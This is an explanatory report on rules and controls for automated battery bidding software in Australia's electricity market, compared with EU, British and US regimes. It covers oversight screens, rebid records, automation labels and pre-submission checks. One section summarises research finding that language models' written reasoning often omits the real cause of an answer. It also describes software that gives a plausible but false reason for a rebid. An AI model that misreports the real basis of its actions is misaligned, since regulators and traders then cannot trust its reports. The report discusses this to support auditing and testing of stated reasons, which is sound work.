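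The test only requires a company to have the ability, so a trader doesn't have to approve each of the hundreds of rebids an agent may send in a day. A company could meet it with a separate program that compares each bid with the battery's measured state of charge, and a control that lets a trader replace the bid.

The wording leaves it unclear whether some set-ups comply. A supplier might show a battery's owner every bid on a live screen but accept changes only by email. The owner could then verify the bids but not adjust them in time. This arrangement meets the literal wording because the owner has one of the two abilities. But the owner could watch the battery follow a bad bid for several intervals before the supplier read the email.

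The AER also doesn't say when a participant must be able to verify a bid. An owner who receives a complete log the next morning can check the previous day's bids but can no longer prevent them. To be sure of complying, however the requirement is read, a company needs to be able to check and change a bid before it takes effect.

The word "independently" also matters because, if the agent and the company's checking program use the same faulty reading of stored energy, a bid that the battery can't deliver will pass the check. A second measurement, or a comparison with the energy that has flowed in and out since the last full charge, would make the check more independent.

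Failing the test does not itself break any rule, and a company that can verify and adjust every bid is still liable if a false one gets through.

### The market review and the rule-maker's response

Pressure for binding rules on bidding software comes partly from an independent review of the National Electricity Market, chaired by the economist Tim Nelson. Its draft report, published in August 2025, asked market bodies and the competition regulator to develop rule changes so that algorithmic bidding would not "distort forecasting and price discovery". Declan Kelly quotes this passage in a RenewEconomy opinion piece, *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, and argues that regulators should first learn much more about how companies use the software.

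The December 2025 final report recommends incremental reforms to address the risks of excessive and algorithmic bidding and to make batteries' state of charge more visible, according to the law firm Ashurst in *What's in the NEM Wholesale Market Settings Review Final Report*. Ashurst notes that the panel removed a draft recommendation for certain actions by the AER.

Energy ministers, except Queensland's, agreed in principle to the Nelson Review's core recommendations. The statement reproduced in WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025) gives three examples: a scheme to support investment, an obligation on some companies to offer contracts for trading, and better visibility of resources that respond to prices. The statement doesn't mention bidding algorithms, so it provides little evidence that ministers regard them as a priority.

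The AEMC has studied bidding software but has not yet made a binding rule on it. Its staff published their paper on algorithmic collusion in July 2024, and the commission sent the review its advice on the draft report in September 2025. In its August 2026 bulletin, the AER still described the obligations under the National Electricity Rules as unchanged. The duties to certify models and to be able to suspend them therefore remain proposals.

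### The European Union requires controls

EU law goes further by making certain controls compulsory. In May 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1106 added Article 5a, on algorithmic trading, to REMIT, the EU's regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. Under Article 5a, a company must have effective systems and risk controls that suit its business. Its trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity and operate within appropriate trading thresholds and limits. The controls must also prevent erroneous orders and keep the systems from contributing to a disorderly market.

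The company must test and monitor its systems and have a plan for dealing with failures. It must notify its national regulator and the EU agency ACER that it trades with algorithms. The national regulator can then ask the company to describe its strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests. The company must keep records that let the regulator check compliance. It doesn't need approval for each new version of its software.

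These duties apply to any market participant that uses algorithmic trading for wholesale energy products. Trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only passes on orders. The AER's definition of auto-bidding lists nearly the same parameters, so a company active in both markets could usually classify its software the same way in each.

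REMIT defines a market participant as a person who enters into transactions or places orders. In Europe, many battery owners hire an optimiser, a company that trades the battery's energy through its own exchange account. The optimiser places the orders, so the duties in Article 5a apply to it. They would normally not apply to a software firm that only licenses a program.

Article 5a closely resembles Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets. Article 17 applies to algorithmic trading in financial instruments, such as electricity futures, and can cover energy companies that do not need a licence as investment firms. Most spot and intraday contracts for physical delivery are not financial instruments, so before 2024 much of the algorithmic trading for batteries fell outside the financial rules. A company that trades both kinds of product must follow both sets of rules.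 The financial rules have detailed technical standards, which require, for example, a function to cancel all open orders, whereas Article 5a states its requirements in general terms.

The EU's AI Act is unlikely to add much to the rules for ordinary bidding software. It sets strict duties, including human oversight, for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. According to the act's recitals, these components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. An agent that decides when to buy and sell would normally fall outside this category because its purpose is commercial.

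A product that also performs a safety function, such as shutting down an overheating battery, could fall within it. The act also defines parts whose failure endangers people or property as safety components, so it is arguable whether software that controls a large share of a grid's batteries qualifies. Simple agents that follow only rules written by people are generally not AI systems under the act.

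### Great Britain and the United States rely on general rules

Great Britain kept its own version of REMIT after leaving the EU. The EU added Article 5a later, so it doesn't apply in Britain, and the British version has no equivalent duty to test the software or notify Ofgem, the energy regulator, of algorithmic trading. The British version still prohibits market manipulation, and Ofgem can penalise a company whose software manipulates the market.

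Companies whose batteries take part in Britain's balancing mechanism, through which the system operator adjusts output close to real time, must also follow the Grid Code. They send the operator physical notifications, which state how much they expect the batteries to produce or consume. Each notification must be the company's best estimate, prepared in line with good industry practice. This requirement is the nearest British counterpart to Australia's clause 4.9.8. An untested program might well fall short of good industry practice, but the code doesn't specify which controls a bidding agent needs. The Financial Conduct Authority's more detailed rules on algorithmic trading apply to financial instruments.

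The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales in most of the United States, has no specific rule on the oversight of bidding agents. Under its market behaviour rules, companies authorised to sell at market-based rates must follow their market's rules when bidding. They must also give market operators accurate information, and they break the rules if they submit false or misleading information without having exercised due diligence to prevent it.

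That exception lets a company cite its controls in its legal defense, which the AER's bulletin does not. Suppose a software error makes a battery report 100 MW of available power when it has only 50 MW. If the owner had tested the software and run a check that should have caught the error, the owner could cite both as evidence of due diligence. FERC's separate rule against manipulation covers fraud and requires intent or recklessness, so an honest coding error would not normally breach it.

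Most of Texas's electricity market is outside FERC's jurisdiction, and the state has its own rules against manipulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed detailed rules for algorithmic futures trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020. It then adopted broad principles that require exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading. Neither the proposal nor the principles covered bids in the physical electricity market.

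### Should regulators address the tools or the outcomes?

The AER's proposals would have moved Australia closer to the European approach, and several companies objected. Tesla wants the same rules for everyone, based on what a plant can do rather than how its owner prepares bids. It argues that special duties for users of bidding software would complicate enforcement and might create loopholes for other companies. It would, however, support a general ban on false, misleading or manipulative conduct across markets, and it asked the AER to state plainly that companies must not use ramp rates to limit the commercial effects of network constraints.

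Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) also asks the AER to judge only whether bids comply. Participants use many other computer systems to run their plants and prepare bids, and the guideline doesn't regulate those. Fluence objects to a requirement for "appropriate" internal management processes because the AER gave no criteria for judging them. The AER can already require a company to explain a bid that looks suspicious.

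Fluence adds that people remain closely involved. It says that on several days of extreme prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept to unusually narrow price ranges, which it attributes to traders taking a larger role. That explanation is plausible, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it, since a program with settings for high prices could do the same.

Neoen told the AER that there is often no clear line between manual and automated bidding. A trader may set the objective while software builds the bid, or write the bid and let software fill in minor fields. Neoen therefore supported principles that apply to any technology, but said it would welcome a clearer explanation of "appropriate oversight". It opposed the certification duty and was particularly concerned about the proposed ability to suspend models, because it considered the software essential for running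 a portfolio. It also conceded that the market could suffer if a large enough share of plants relied on the same third-party software without proper separation between customers.

EnergyAustralia also wants enforcement to focus on conduct, but it would add clear expectations about control. In its submission to the AER, it proposed three tiers:

- Accountability: who is responsible for a bid, however it came about.
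- Oversight: what a participant must be able to do to monitor automated bids and intervene.
- Risk management: which internal processes keep the software within its intended limits.

The tiers would not prescribe a particular technical solution. EnergyAustralia wants participants using third-party services to still be able to verify, adjust or override bids, and it considers direct submission to AEMO without oversight an unacceptable compliance risk. It supports the AB label but opposes any duty to publish how a company's software works. It says established companies typically have in-house systems with tests, override controls and audit trails, while newer entrants may be less sure of their obligations. EnergyAustralia would therefore probably spend less to meet these expectations than its newer competitors.

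The Justice and Equity Centre, an independent law and policy organisation that represents disadvantaged consumers, argued to the AER that this debate misses the main problem, which is that the AER can't distinguish a legitimate rebid from one made to push up prices, whether a person or a program sent it. The Centre called the proposed new duties too vague to enforce and doubted that labelling automated rebids would reduce collusion. It wants rule changes that would let the regulator assess a rebid in light of the owner's whole portfolio and how concentrated the market is.

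In a hypothetical example, a company owns a battery and a 400 MW gas plant running at full power. It withdraws 50 MW of battery capacity, citing a changed price forecast, and the regional price rises from $300 to $5,000 per MWh for five minutes. The company forgoes $1,250 in battery sales but keeps the stored energy, and its gas plant earns about $157,000 more. The forecast may really have changed, so the rebid can look valid on its own, and a regulator can see the company's incentive only by also looking at the gas plant.

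Software shared by competitors raises a similar difficulty. Fluence says its system keeps each participant's units separate and that no two customers use it in the same way. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) found in Australian data that bids built by the same provider move together, and more strongly after a disclosure reform made scarcity easier to observe. Batteries responding to the same information will often make similar choices, so this doesn't prove collusion. But keeping customer accounts separate doesn't guarantee that customers bid independently, and a regulator that examines each bid alone would miss the pattern.

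Tesla, Fluence and Neoen are right that a false bid does the same harm whether a person or a program wrote it. Their argument is weaker where a breach is hard to detect. The AER can't ask companies to explain each of 73 million rebids a year, and a reserve that can't be delivered may go unnoticed until a disturbance. In such cases, a duty to control the software could prevent harmful breaches that the AER might never find after the event.

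The companies also say that thorough testing and oversight are already normal. If so, a general duty to have such controls would add little work for careful companies beyond showing that they comply, and it would also apply to less careful ones. Their objection to certifying every model is stronger, because certification could delay urgent fixes. Article 5a shows that a law can require controls and tests without prior approval of each release. However, its terms are broad, so an Australian version would need criteria for "appropriate" controls to answer Fluence's objection. It also would not resolve the Justice and Equity Centre's concern about portfolios.

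### The rules by control and legal force

In this table, "binding" means a regulator or court can penalise a company for failing to comply. The entries for Britain and the United States cover physical electricity trading but not the separate rules for financial instruments.

| Control or duty | Australia (NEM) | European Union | Great Britain | United States (FERC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for automated bids or orders | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding |
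| No false or manipulative bids | Binding: clause 3.8.22A | Binding: REMIT, Article 5 | Binding: British REMIT | Binding, with a due diligence exception for false information |
| Bids that match what the plant can do | Binding: clause 4.9.8 | Not in Article 5a; other market and grid rules apply | Binding: best estimate under the Grid Code | Binding through market rules |
| A reason for each rebid | Binding: clause 3.8.22 | Not in REMIT | No general rule | No general FERC rule |
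| Ability to verify or adjust automated bids | Advised | Not named, but effective risk controls are binding | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Limits that prevent erroneous bids or orders | Risk management advised | Binding: Article 5a | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Testing and monitoring of software | Checks on suppliers advised; certification only proposed | Binding: Article 5a | No specific rule | No specific rule |
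| Plans for a system failure | Advised for third-party services | Binding: Article 5a | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Ability to suspend the software | Proposed in March 2026; not in the bulletin | Not named in Article 5a | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Telling the regulator about automation | AB label proposed; not in the bulletin | Binding: Article 5a | No specific rule | No specific rule |
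| Records of automated decisions | Rebid records binding; extra detail on automation advised | Binding: Article 5a | No specific rule | No specific rule |

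## Making automated bids visible, before and after they are sent

The Australian Energy Regulator advises verifying automated bids, but a trader can only do this if a screen shows the bid while there is still time to change it. Someone investigating the same bid a year later needs much more information, because the forecasts, the settings and probably the software will have changed. A company therefore needs a short display for the person on shift and a full record for later investigation.

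### What the person on shift needs to see

Nobody can read a whole rebid in five minutes. A battery's energy bid has ten discharging and ten charging quantities for every dispatch interval. At 5.05 pm, 131 intervals remain before the NEM's trading day ends at 4 am, so the bid has 2,620 quantities left to run, not counting any reserves. Many of these quantities can change at once (Fluence, 2026). The display should therefore show how a new bid differs from the one AEMO already holds.

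Suppose the 100 MW battery from the earlier examples holds 100 MWh just after 5 pm. The price is $160 and should stay there until six. AEMO forecasts $300 for the hour after that, so the agent has kept the energy back. At 5.02 pm a new AEMO forecast cuts the price for that hour to $130, and the agent prepares a rebid to sell straight away. Ten seconds later, just before the rebid goes out, the trader should see something like this:

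| Item | Display at 5.02 pm and 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Standing bid, as AEMO holds it | 100 MW at $300 until 6 pm, then 100 MW at $100 until 6.55 pm |
| Next bid | 100 MW at $150 from 5.05 to 6 pm, then no discharge available |
| Difference | Price down by $150 for 11 intervals; 100 MW withdrawn for the 11 intervals from 6 pm |
| Reason | AEMO forecast for 6 to 7 pm down from $300 to $130 |
| Age of inputs | Forecast 10 seconds; battery telemetry 4 seconds; dispatch price 1 minute 55 seconds |
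| Stored energy | 100 MWh now, as planned; 8 MWh planned for 6.05 pm |
| Target and output | Target 0 MW; output 0 MW |
| Active limits and overrides | Minimum store of 8 MWh (day trader, 2.10 pm, until midnight) |

The "difference" line covers the whole day because a trader who looked only at the next interval would see 100 MW of cheaper power and miss the 100 MW withdrawn at six. The withdrawal is legitimate here, since the battery can sell its energy only once, but other companies and AEMO may have been counting on that capacity.

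Declared availability also needs a label. EnergyAustralia told the AER that some participants adjust it to match the energy they expect to have, while others keep it constant and manage the battery with energy limits alone. "100 MW available at 9 pm" can therefore mean that the battery is expected to have energy to sell, or only that its inverters work.

The age of an input should run from when its source produced it, because a broken feed can keep delivering the same forecast in a new file every five minutes. The acceptable age depends on the input. A six-minute-old dispatch price is overdue, because AEMO publishes one every five minutes, but a half-hourly forecast of that age is normal. Neoen told the AER that a delay in one of the many data streams behind a bid can be a reason to rebid again within the same interval.

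The stored energy reading is most useful when shown next to the planned level. If the battery should hold 60 MWh at 5.30 pm but holds 52, it will run out about five minutes early at full power, and the trader can see this half an hour before it happens. Output also needs to be compared with the level planned for that moment. A battery halfway through a ramp from zero to 100 MW should be producing 50 MW, so an alarm that only compares output with the final target would go off during almost every ramp.

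The same screen should show active overrides, because they can make a working agent look faulty. In Fluence's Mosaic software, traders can add economic constraints that steer the plan, or set a bid's price, volume, availability and reason by hand. If someone enters a restriction for Tuesday's maintenance and forgets to remove it, the battery could sit idle on Wednesday. Showing who set each restriction, when they set it, and when it expires is an easy way to catch this.

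A person can't study up to 288 rebids a day for each battery, so the display should highlight unusual ones and leave the rest in a list. A sensible filter would flag large withdrawals, offers outside the usual price range and bids based on overdue data.

### Comparing the company's copy with AEMO's

AEMO dispatches the battery from its own copy of the bid. If AEMO rejects a rebid, or the connection drops before the rebid arrives, the company's database may show the new bid as current while the old one stays in force. In the example, the screen would show the battery selling 100 MW from 5.05 pm, but the battery would sit idle. A colleague who enters a bid through another system can cause the same mismatch.

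The "standing bid" on the display should therefore come from what AEMO has accepted, never from the agent's list of sent files. An acknowledgement proves that AEMO received the file. Comparing the quantities as well would catch errors in how the company stores or displays it, including mistakes about time. The NEM uses eastern standard time all year, so a screen that assumes Sydney time will be an hour out, or 12 dispatch intervals, during daylight saving. AEMO also labels each interval by its end time, which makes it easy to shift a whole bid by five minutes by mistake.

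The dispatch target also provides a check that doesn't depend on the company's database. If the regional price is $160, a battery that offers 100 MW at $150 should normally get a target of 100 MW. If the target is zero, AEMO may have a different bid from the one in the database. But a network constraint, a ramping limit or a commitment to supply reserves could also explain the gap, so a single unexpected target is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the bids differ.

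Telemetry adds a third set of numbers. For ramp rates and the limits on regulation services, AEMO's calculation uses the bid or the plant's telemetry, whichever is more restrictive. Where the telemetry is tighter, the AER asks participants in its current Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline (October 2024) to send a rebid that matches it. A company that compares only its own bid file with AEMO's copy would miss the difference, since both could show the same outdated value.

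Some differences are normal, and if each one triggered an alarm, people would soon learn to ignore alarms. The suggested times in this table are meant to leave most of a dispatch interval for a response.

| Difference | Response |
|---|---|
| No acknowledgement 30 seconds after sending | Alarm |
| Rejection by AEMO | Alarm |
| A bid at AEMO that neither the agent nor a trader sent | Alarm |
| Different quantities for any of the next three intervals | Alarm |
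| Telemetry tighter than the bid | Alarm and new rebid |
| Two targets in a row that the bid, price and known constraints don't explain | Alarm |
| Several rebids in one interval, with AEMO holding the last | Log only |
| A new bid not yet sent | Log only |

### What Australian rules require of the record

The Australian Energy Market Commission's *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in Good Faith) Rule 2015 No. 13* (2015) requires participants to give the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) a brief, specific and verifiable reason for each rebid and the time of the event that prompted it. AEMO's *Rebid explanation* describes the bid file element for these details.

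The AER's guideline expands this into five fields. The reason can have up to 500 characters and should, where appropriate, include values from before and after the change. The event time is when the change happened. A category code gives the type of change: P for the plant, A for an AEMO forecast or dispatch result, F for a financial or commercial change, and E for the correction of an error. The other two fields record when the participant became aware of the change and when it decided to rebid. Only the reason and the event time are compulsory; the AER requests the others so it can verify the reason.

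If several events led to a rebid, the participant names the most significant one and adds "see log" or "SL". The AER can then ask for the log. One reason can cover several units if it applies to all of them. An agent that rebids four batteries after a forecast change can give the same reason for each, but if one of them also has a failed inverter, that battery needs its own rebid and reason.

The times are hard to define for software because they depend on when the *participant* became aware of a change, and the AER hasn't explained how this applies when no employee saw the data. The cautious reading is that the company becomes aware when its system receives the data, since a later time would shorten the apparent delay. Delay matters because a participant must rebid as soon as practicable after becoming aware, and the AER says that waiting for commercial advantage is unlikely to be an acceptable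 excuse. If an agent's settings hold every finished rebid until a few seconds before the deadline, the records will show the gap between decision and sending day after day.

Rebids made shortly before dispatch, in what the rules call the late rebidding period, need a contemporaneous record as well as the short reason. This record must include:

- the material conditions and circumstances that led to the rebid
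- the participant's reasons for making it
- the time of each relevant event
- the time when the participant first became aware of each event

The AER expects more detail in the late-rebid record than in the 500-character reason, including every trigger if there were several. When the AEMC introduced the duty in 2015, trading intervals lasted 30 minutes and the late period began 15 minutes before each one. Trading intervals now last five minutes, so a company should check the current definition before it relies on a cut-off. The exact cut-off matters little for an agent that rebids every five minutes, because many of its rebids will change something in the next 15 minutes. Recording every rebid to the late-rebid standard is simpler.

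The AER's August 2026 bulletin makes this easier by saying that automatic system logs will count as a contemporaneous record if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision. It suggests including the instructions the program relied on, the triggers and their thresholds, and any standing instructions to an outside provider. These suggestions are not binding, but the rules still require four items. A log could therefore meet the bulletin's general description and still fall short for a late rebid if it doesn't record when the bidder became aware of the event that prompted the rebid.

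The record doesn't have to be a single document either. The AER's guideline lets participants note where the various sources are and broadly what was happening at the time. This only works if the company keeps the sources. A reference to "the AEMO forecast of 5.02 pm" is useless once an automatic clean-up has deleted the company's copy of that forecast.

If there is time to correct a mistake in the reason for a rebid, the participant sends a new rebid with the category E. Otherwise, it describes the error in its log. In either case, it should alert the AER within two business days of finding the error. The AER says it may ask about the source of the errors if it receives many corrections, and a template with a frozen time stamp could put the same false event time in 36 rebids in three hours.

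### How long Europe requires records to be kept

European exchanges don't collect a reason for each order, so the company's own log may be the only evidence of why an agent traded. Article 5a of REMIT is mainly about what that log contains, which must be enough for the national regulator to check compliance.

The rules for financial instruments are more exact about how long firms must keep records. The technical standards under MiFID II require firms that use high-frequency algorithmic trading to keep details of each order for five years after they submit it. This duty would not normally apply to a battery company that trades only physical power. Five years is still a reasonable target for its bidding records, including in Australia, because investigations can begin long after the event and storage costs little. At one 200-kilobyte record per dispatch interval, a year's 105,120 records would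 fill about 21 gigabytes.

### A sample record

This is a record of the example rebid. All the values are invented, and the times are in NEM time.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rebid | Number 118 of the trading day; replaces number 117 |
| Event | AEMO half-hourly price forecast, published 17:02:10 |
| Before and after | 18:00–19:00: $300 to $130; 19:00–20:00: $180 to $120 |
| Other inputs | Dispatch price $160 (17:00:25); stored energy 100 MWh and available power 100 MW (17:02:16) |
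| Trigger and threshold | T-07: change of $20 or more in the forecast for any of the next three hours; observed change $170 |
| Decision logic | Most valuable plan within limits; rebid if the gain exceeds $500. New plan $14,500; existing bid $11,900 at the new prices |
| Software and settings | Optimiser 4.2.1; settings file 61; minimum store 8 MWh |
| Output | 17:05–18:00: 100 MW from the $300 band to the $150 band. 18:00–18:55: available discharge from 100 MW to 0 MW |
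| Category and times | A; eventTime 170210; awareTime 170214; decisionTime 170219 |
| Reason sent to AEMO | "AEMO 30-min forecast at 17:02 cut 18:00–19:00 price from $300 to $130 and 19:00–20:00 from $180 to $120. Current price $160. Discharge moved forward to 17:05–18:00." |
| Human action | None on this rebid; day trader set the minimum store at 14:10 |
| Transmission | Sent 17:02:21; acknowledged by AEMO 17:02:23 |

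The two plan values assume even ramps at each end. Under the new bid, the battery would sell about 88 MWh at $160 before six and 4 MWh at $130 while it ramps down. Under the old bid, it would sell all 92 MWh at $130. The gain of about $2,600 explains why the agent acted, which a list of prices alone would not.

With the saved inputs, settings file and software version, another person can rerun the calculation and should get the same bid. The bulletin doesn't mention version numbers, but without them, if a newer version of the software produces a different bid, nobody can tell whether the old record was wrong or the software changed.

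The inputs need particular care when the agent uses its own price forecast. The AER can check a claim about an AEMO forecast against AEMO's data, but it can check a claim about a private forecast only if the company saved that forecast. Such a rebid also has no obvious category. Tesla complains that the current codes fit batteries badly, and would like them to cover errors in AEMO or in-house forecasts and a general "change in market conditions". A code for forecast errors would help, but "change in market conditions" could describe nearly any rebid, so it would need to be accompanied by a precise reason.

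### Would a label for automated rebids help?

In March, the AER proposed labelling automated rebids with the letters AB, which would give the example rebid the code A-AB. EnergyAustralia considers the label proportionate. SEC Energy, a company owned by the Victorian government, calls it simple and effective in its submission, *Consultation Paper* (2026).

Fluence, Tesla and Neoen oppose the label. Fluence expects that many companies would put AB on everything. Neoen thinks a yes-or-no label could mislead, because people and software share the work on many rebids. ENGIE, which runs gas plants and batteries, told the AER that it doesn't oppose more transparency but expects nothing meaningful from this label.

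Tesla adds that the volume and type of rebids already make automated ones easy to identify, but Fluence says that rebids dictated by a person can be indistinguishable from automated ones. Tesla may be right about a battery's general pattern and Fluence about a single bid, but a regulator can't use the pattern to determine whether a person or software made a particular bid. Both companies agree that the bidder's own records contain this information. The AER would have to ask each company for its records, which is practical for a few suspicious bids but slow for a whole market.

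Reliable labels would have helped in studying the price spikes of June 2025 and June 2026. Anyone could have used them to test Fluence's view that traders took a larger role in 2025, and to count the manual rebids in 2026. Tesla asked what the AER would use the information for, and these are two examples.

But the AB label would do this badly if companies applied it to everything, as Fluence predicts and the AER's broad definition of auto-bidding would allow. A trader who raises the minimum store from 8 to 50 MWh may cause a large withdrawal, yet the resulting rebid would carry the same label as a routine response to a forecast. A label would be more informative if it marked the rarer bids that a person wrote or directly caused by changing a setting. Agents already need to log these actions, so they could add the label automatically.

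The Justice and Equity Centre told the AER that labels may help trace AI's part in a problem afterwards, but only if the regulator can process all the bids. Even a good label wouldn't identify a manipulative bid. The label remains a proposal until the AER reopens the guideline review.

### A register of triggers

EnergyAustralia wants to reduce the number of near-identical notes that a battery produces when its stored energy changes between intervals. A participant would keep a register of the conditions that make its software rebid. The register could serve as the contemporaneous record for routine rebids, with separate notes only for new or unusual triggers. Participants without a register would still have to write full notes, which would give them a reason to set one up.

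The entry for trigger T-07 in the sample record might read: "If AEMO's price forecast for any of the next three hours changes by $20 or more, calculate a new plan. Category A. In force since 3 August 2026." The company wrote the entry before the event, so it can show that it didn't invent the trigger afterwards. A dated register would also let a new trader learn quickly what makes the agent act.

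The entry can't replace the record of each rebid. It describes what would cause a rebid on any day, while an investigator needs to know what happened on a particular day, such as that the forecast fell by $170 at 5.02 pm. The rules require the times for late rebids anyway. With an optimising agent, a trigger explains only why the program ran a new calculation. The same $20 change might lead it to sell, buy or leave the bid alone, depending on how much energy is stored and the prices in other hours.

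It would be better to keep the register and have every log entry refer to it, as the sample does, with the observed value and the time. Software can add both with almost no extra work. Fluence doesn't regard the existing requirements as a burden, and Tesla considers them sufficient. Both companies sell the software that produces such records, so they have an interest in saying this, but their view suggests that extra notes mainly burden people who still write them by hand.

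SEC Energy goes further than EnergyAustralia and suggests a single note for all battery rebids, possibly with a standard reason such as "Autobidder Optimisation". That phrase identifies the tool but no event, so nobody could verify it. It would probably fail the current requirement for a specific and verifiable reason.

Standard phrases would also make an existing complaint worse. AFMA says a number of its members find that the reasons some auto-bidders give are inadequate for assessing a bid's purpose. AFMA doesn't give examples or say how many members complained, and some of those members may compete with the batteries in question. The complaint is still plausible, since a program can easily reuse one vague sentence thousands of times.

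The rules require a rebid reason to identify the event that led to the change, but not the change's commercial purpose. "AEMO cut the 6 pm forecast from $300 to $130" is specific and verifiable, but a competitor can't tell from it whether the owner also hoped to raise the price after 6 pm by withdrawing 100 MW. A longer reason from the same software wouldn't settle that question. An investigator would need to see the plan values, the settings and the owner's wider portfolio.

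### Can the software explain itself?

Tesla told the AER that bidding software "can be instructed to articulate clearly the train of thought" behind a rebid. Tesla didn't explain how, and its submission includes no example or test. If the claim were right, a company could get a reason from the software whenever it needed one and would have less need for detailed logs.

A program can produce a plausible reason without using the information that caused the bid. In many designs, one part of the software calculates the plan and another writes the text. Suppose the battery has just supplied a frequency service that drained 20 MWh, so the optimiser withdraws capacity. The text module then cites the largest recent change it can find, a $40 fall in a forecast. The forecast did fall, so the reason passes a simple check against AEMO's data, but the fall didn't cause the rebid. EnergyAustralia's warning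 about reasons constructed in retrospect applies here.

Research on language models suggests that explanations in fluent prose deserve particular caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

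In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced calculations inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had not used.

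The research organisation METR reported more encouraging results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When hints were so complex that the models had to work through them in writing, the models almost always revealed that they had used them. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies, and none of the studies tested bidding software, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a rebid reason would be wrong.

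How far this research applies to Tesla's bidding software depends on how the software is designed. Tesla says the AI in bidding software is very different from large language models. If an optimiser makes the plan, it doesn't produce reasoning in words, but it can report which constraints limited the plan and what each option was worth, and those figures come directly from the calculation. If a language model then turns the figures into prose, METR's encouraging result doesn't apply, because the language model didn't work out the bid, and its text could omit or misstate the actual reason for it.

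A company can test a stated reason by changing the supposed cause and running the calculation again. In the sample, it would restore the old forecast and keep everything else the same. If the agent then holds the energy until six, the forecast change caused the rebid, but if it still sells at once, the stated reason is wrong or incomplete. When two events happen together, such as a fall in the forecast and a fault that cuts available power, each might be enough to cause the same withdrawal. Undoing either one alone would then change nothing, so the reviewer would have to undo both.

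The agent should log each input, trigger and result as it occurs, in a file that nobody can edit afterwards. A fixed template can then turn those entries into the reason given to AEMO for a rebid, stating the name of the event, the value before, the value after and the time, so that a reviewer can trace each detail to a logged value. A generated summary may still help a trader who has to make sense of 40 rebids at the start of a shift. The company should label it as generated, store it separately and not send it to the AER as the contemporaneous record.

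## Checks that block a bad bid before it is sent

A trader who oversees five batteries may face 1,440 rebids a day, or one a minute, each with hundreds or thousands of quantities. Nobody can read them all, so software has to enforce some limits automatically. A pre-submission check is a program that tests each bid against set limits before it goes to the market. It can check thousands of quantities in a fraction of a second, so the trader only has to deal with the few bids that fail.

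A check can reject a bad bid, cap it at the limit and send it, or hold it until a person approves it. In the NEM, blocking a bid can do harm because AEMO keeps using the previous one. Suppose a nearly empty battery is still offering 100 MW. The agent tries to withdraw the offer, but a check rejects the rebid because it also contains a price based on an old forecast. AEMO will then keep sending the battery targets after it is empty. A check for the NEM therefore has to compare each new bid with the one it would replace, and let through any change that brings the offer closer to what the battery can deliver.

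The limits in this table are illustrations for a battery that can charge or discharge at 100 MW and store 200 MWh.

| Check | Example limit | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Format | AEMO's file rules | Reject; alarm |
| Age of data | Telemetry 30 seconds; dispatch price 6 minutes | Block price changes; allow cuts in availability |
| Price range | No discharge below $0; no charging above $300 | Hold |
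| Volume | 100 MW in each direction | Cap |
| Stored energy | Always between 0 and 200 MWh | Cap; agent plans again |
| Reserves already sold | Energy and reserves together within 100 MW | Cap the energy offer |
| Contractual energy | 20 MWh kept back | Cap |
| Change from the last bid | 100 MW, unless a logged event explains it | Hold, with a deadline |
| Rebids per interval | Three | Block price changes until the next interval; alarm |

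### Format, age of data, price and volume

AEMO already applies strict format checks, as Tesla points out. A company that runs the same checks before submitting has more time to fix errors, since a rejection ten seconds before the deadline leaves almost no chance to correct the file. These checks catch missing fields and prices in the wrong order, but a correctly formatted bid can still contain the wrong quantity or price.

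A check on the age of input data catches a frozen feed but not current data that is wrong. When the price forecast is too old, the agent should stop changing its prices. It must still be able to reduce the quantity it offers, because live telemetry may show that the battery is running out.

The price check has two stages in the NEM, because a bid's ten prices become fixed at 12.30 pm on the day before dispatch. The first stage tests those prices and can catch a misplaced decimal point that turns $300 into $3. If it runs in the morning, a person has time to review a held bid. The second stage tests which price bands each rebid uses. It catches an offer to discharge 100 MW at −$1,000, which would sell at almost any price, but misses an offer at $150 when the battery should wait for $300.

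A price limit that is too tight can block a correct bid during a shortage. Suppose that after a year of calm evenings, a company forbids the agent bidding for its 100 MW battery to offer energy above $1,000/MWh. At 5 pm on a cold, windless day, the battery holds 50 MWh. The price is $400/MWh, and AEMO forecasts $20,000/MWh for the half-hour from 7 pm. The agent tries to move all 100 MW into a band at $15,000/MWh to save the battery's energy for then. The check rejects the rebid, so the existing bid of 100 MW at $300/MWh stays in force and the battery is empty by about 5.30 pm. It earns about $20,000 instead of $1 million, and the region loses 100 MW of supply during the shortage. If the check lowered the offer to $1,000/MWh instead of rejecting it, the battery would still discharge too early if the price passed that level before 7 pm.

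The company could allow higher prices whenever AEMO forecasts a shortage, but forecasts sometimes miss shortages. Strict limits on discharging at low prices and charging at high prices, with loose limits on discharging at high prices, would be safer. If an offer is too high, the owner usually loses only a sale, although the offer can also raise the price for buyers.

The volume check is simpler because a 100 MW battery can never deliver 101 MW. It catches mistakes such as entering kilowatts as megawatts, but not a full-power bid in the wrong direction or at the wrong time.

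### Can the battery deliver the bid?

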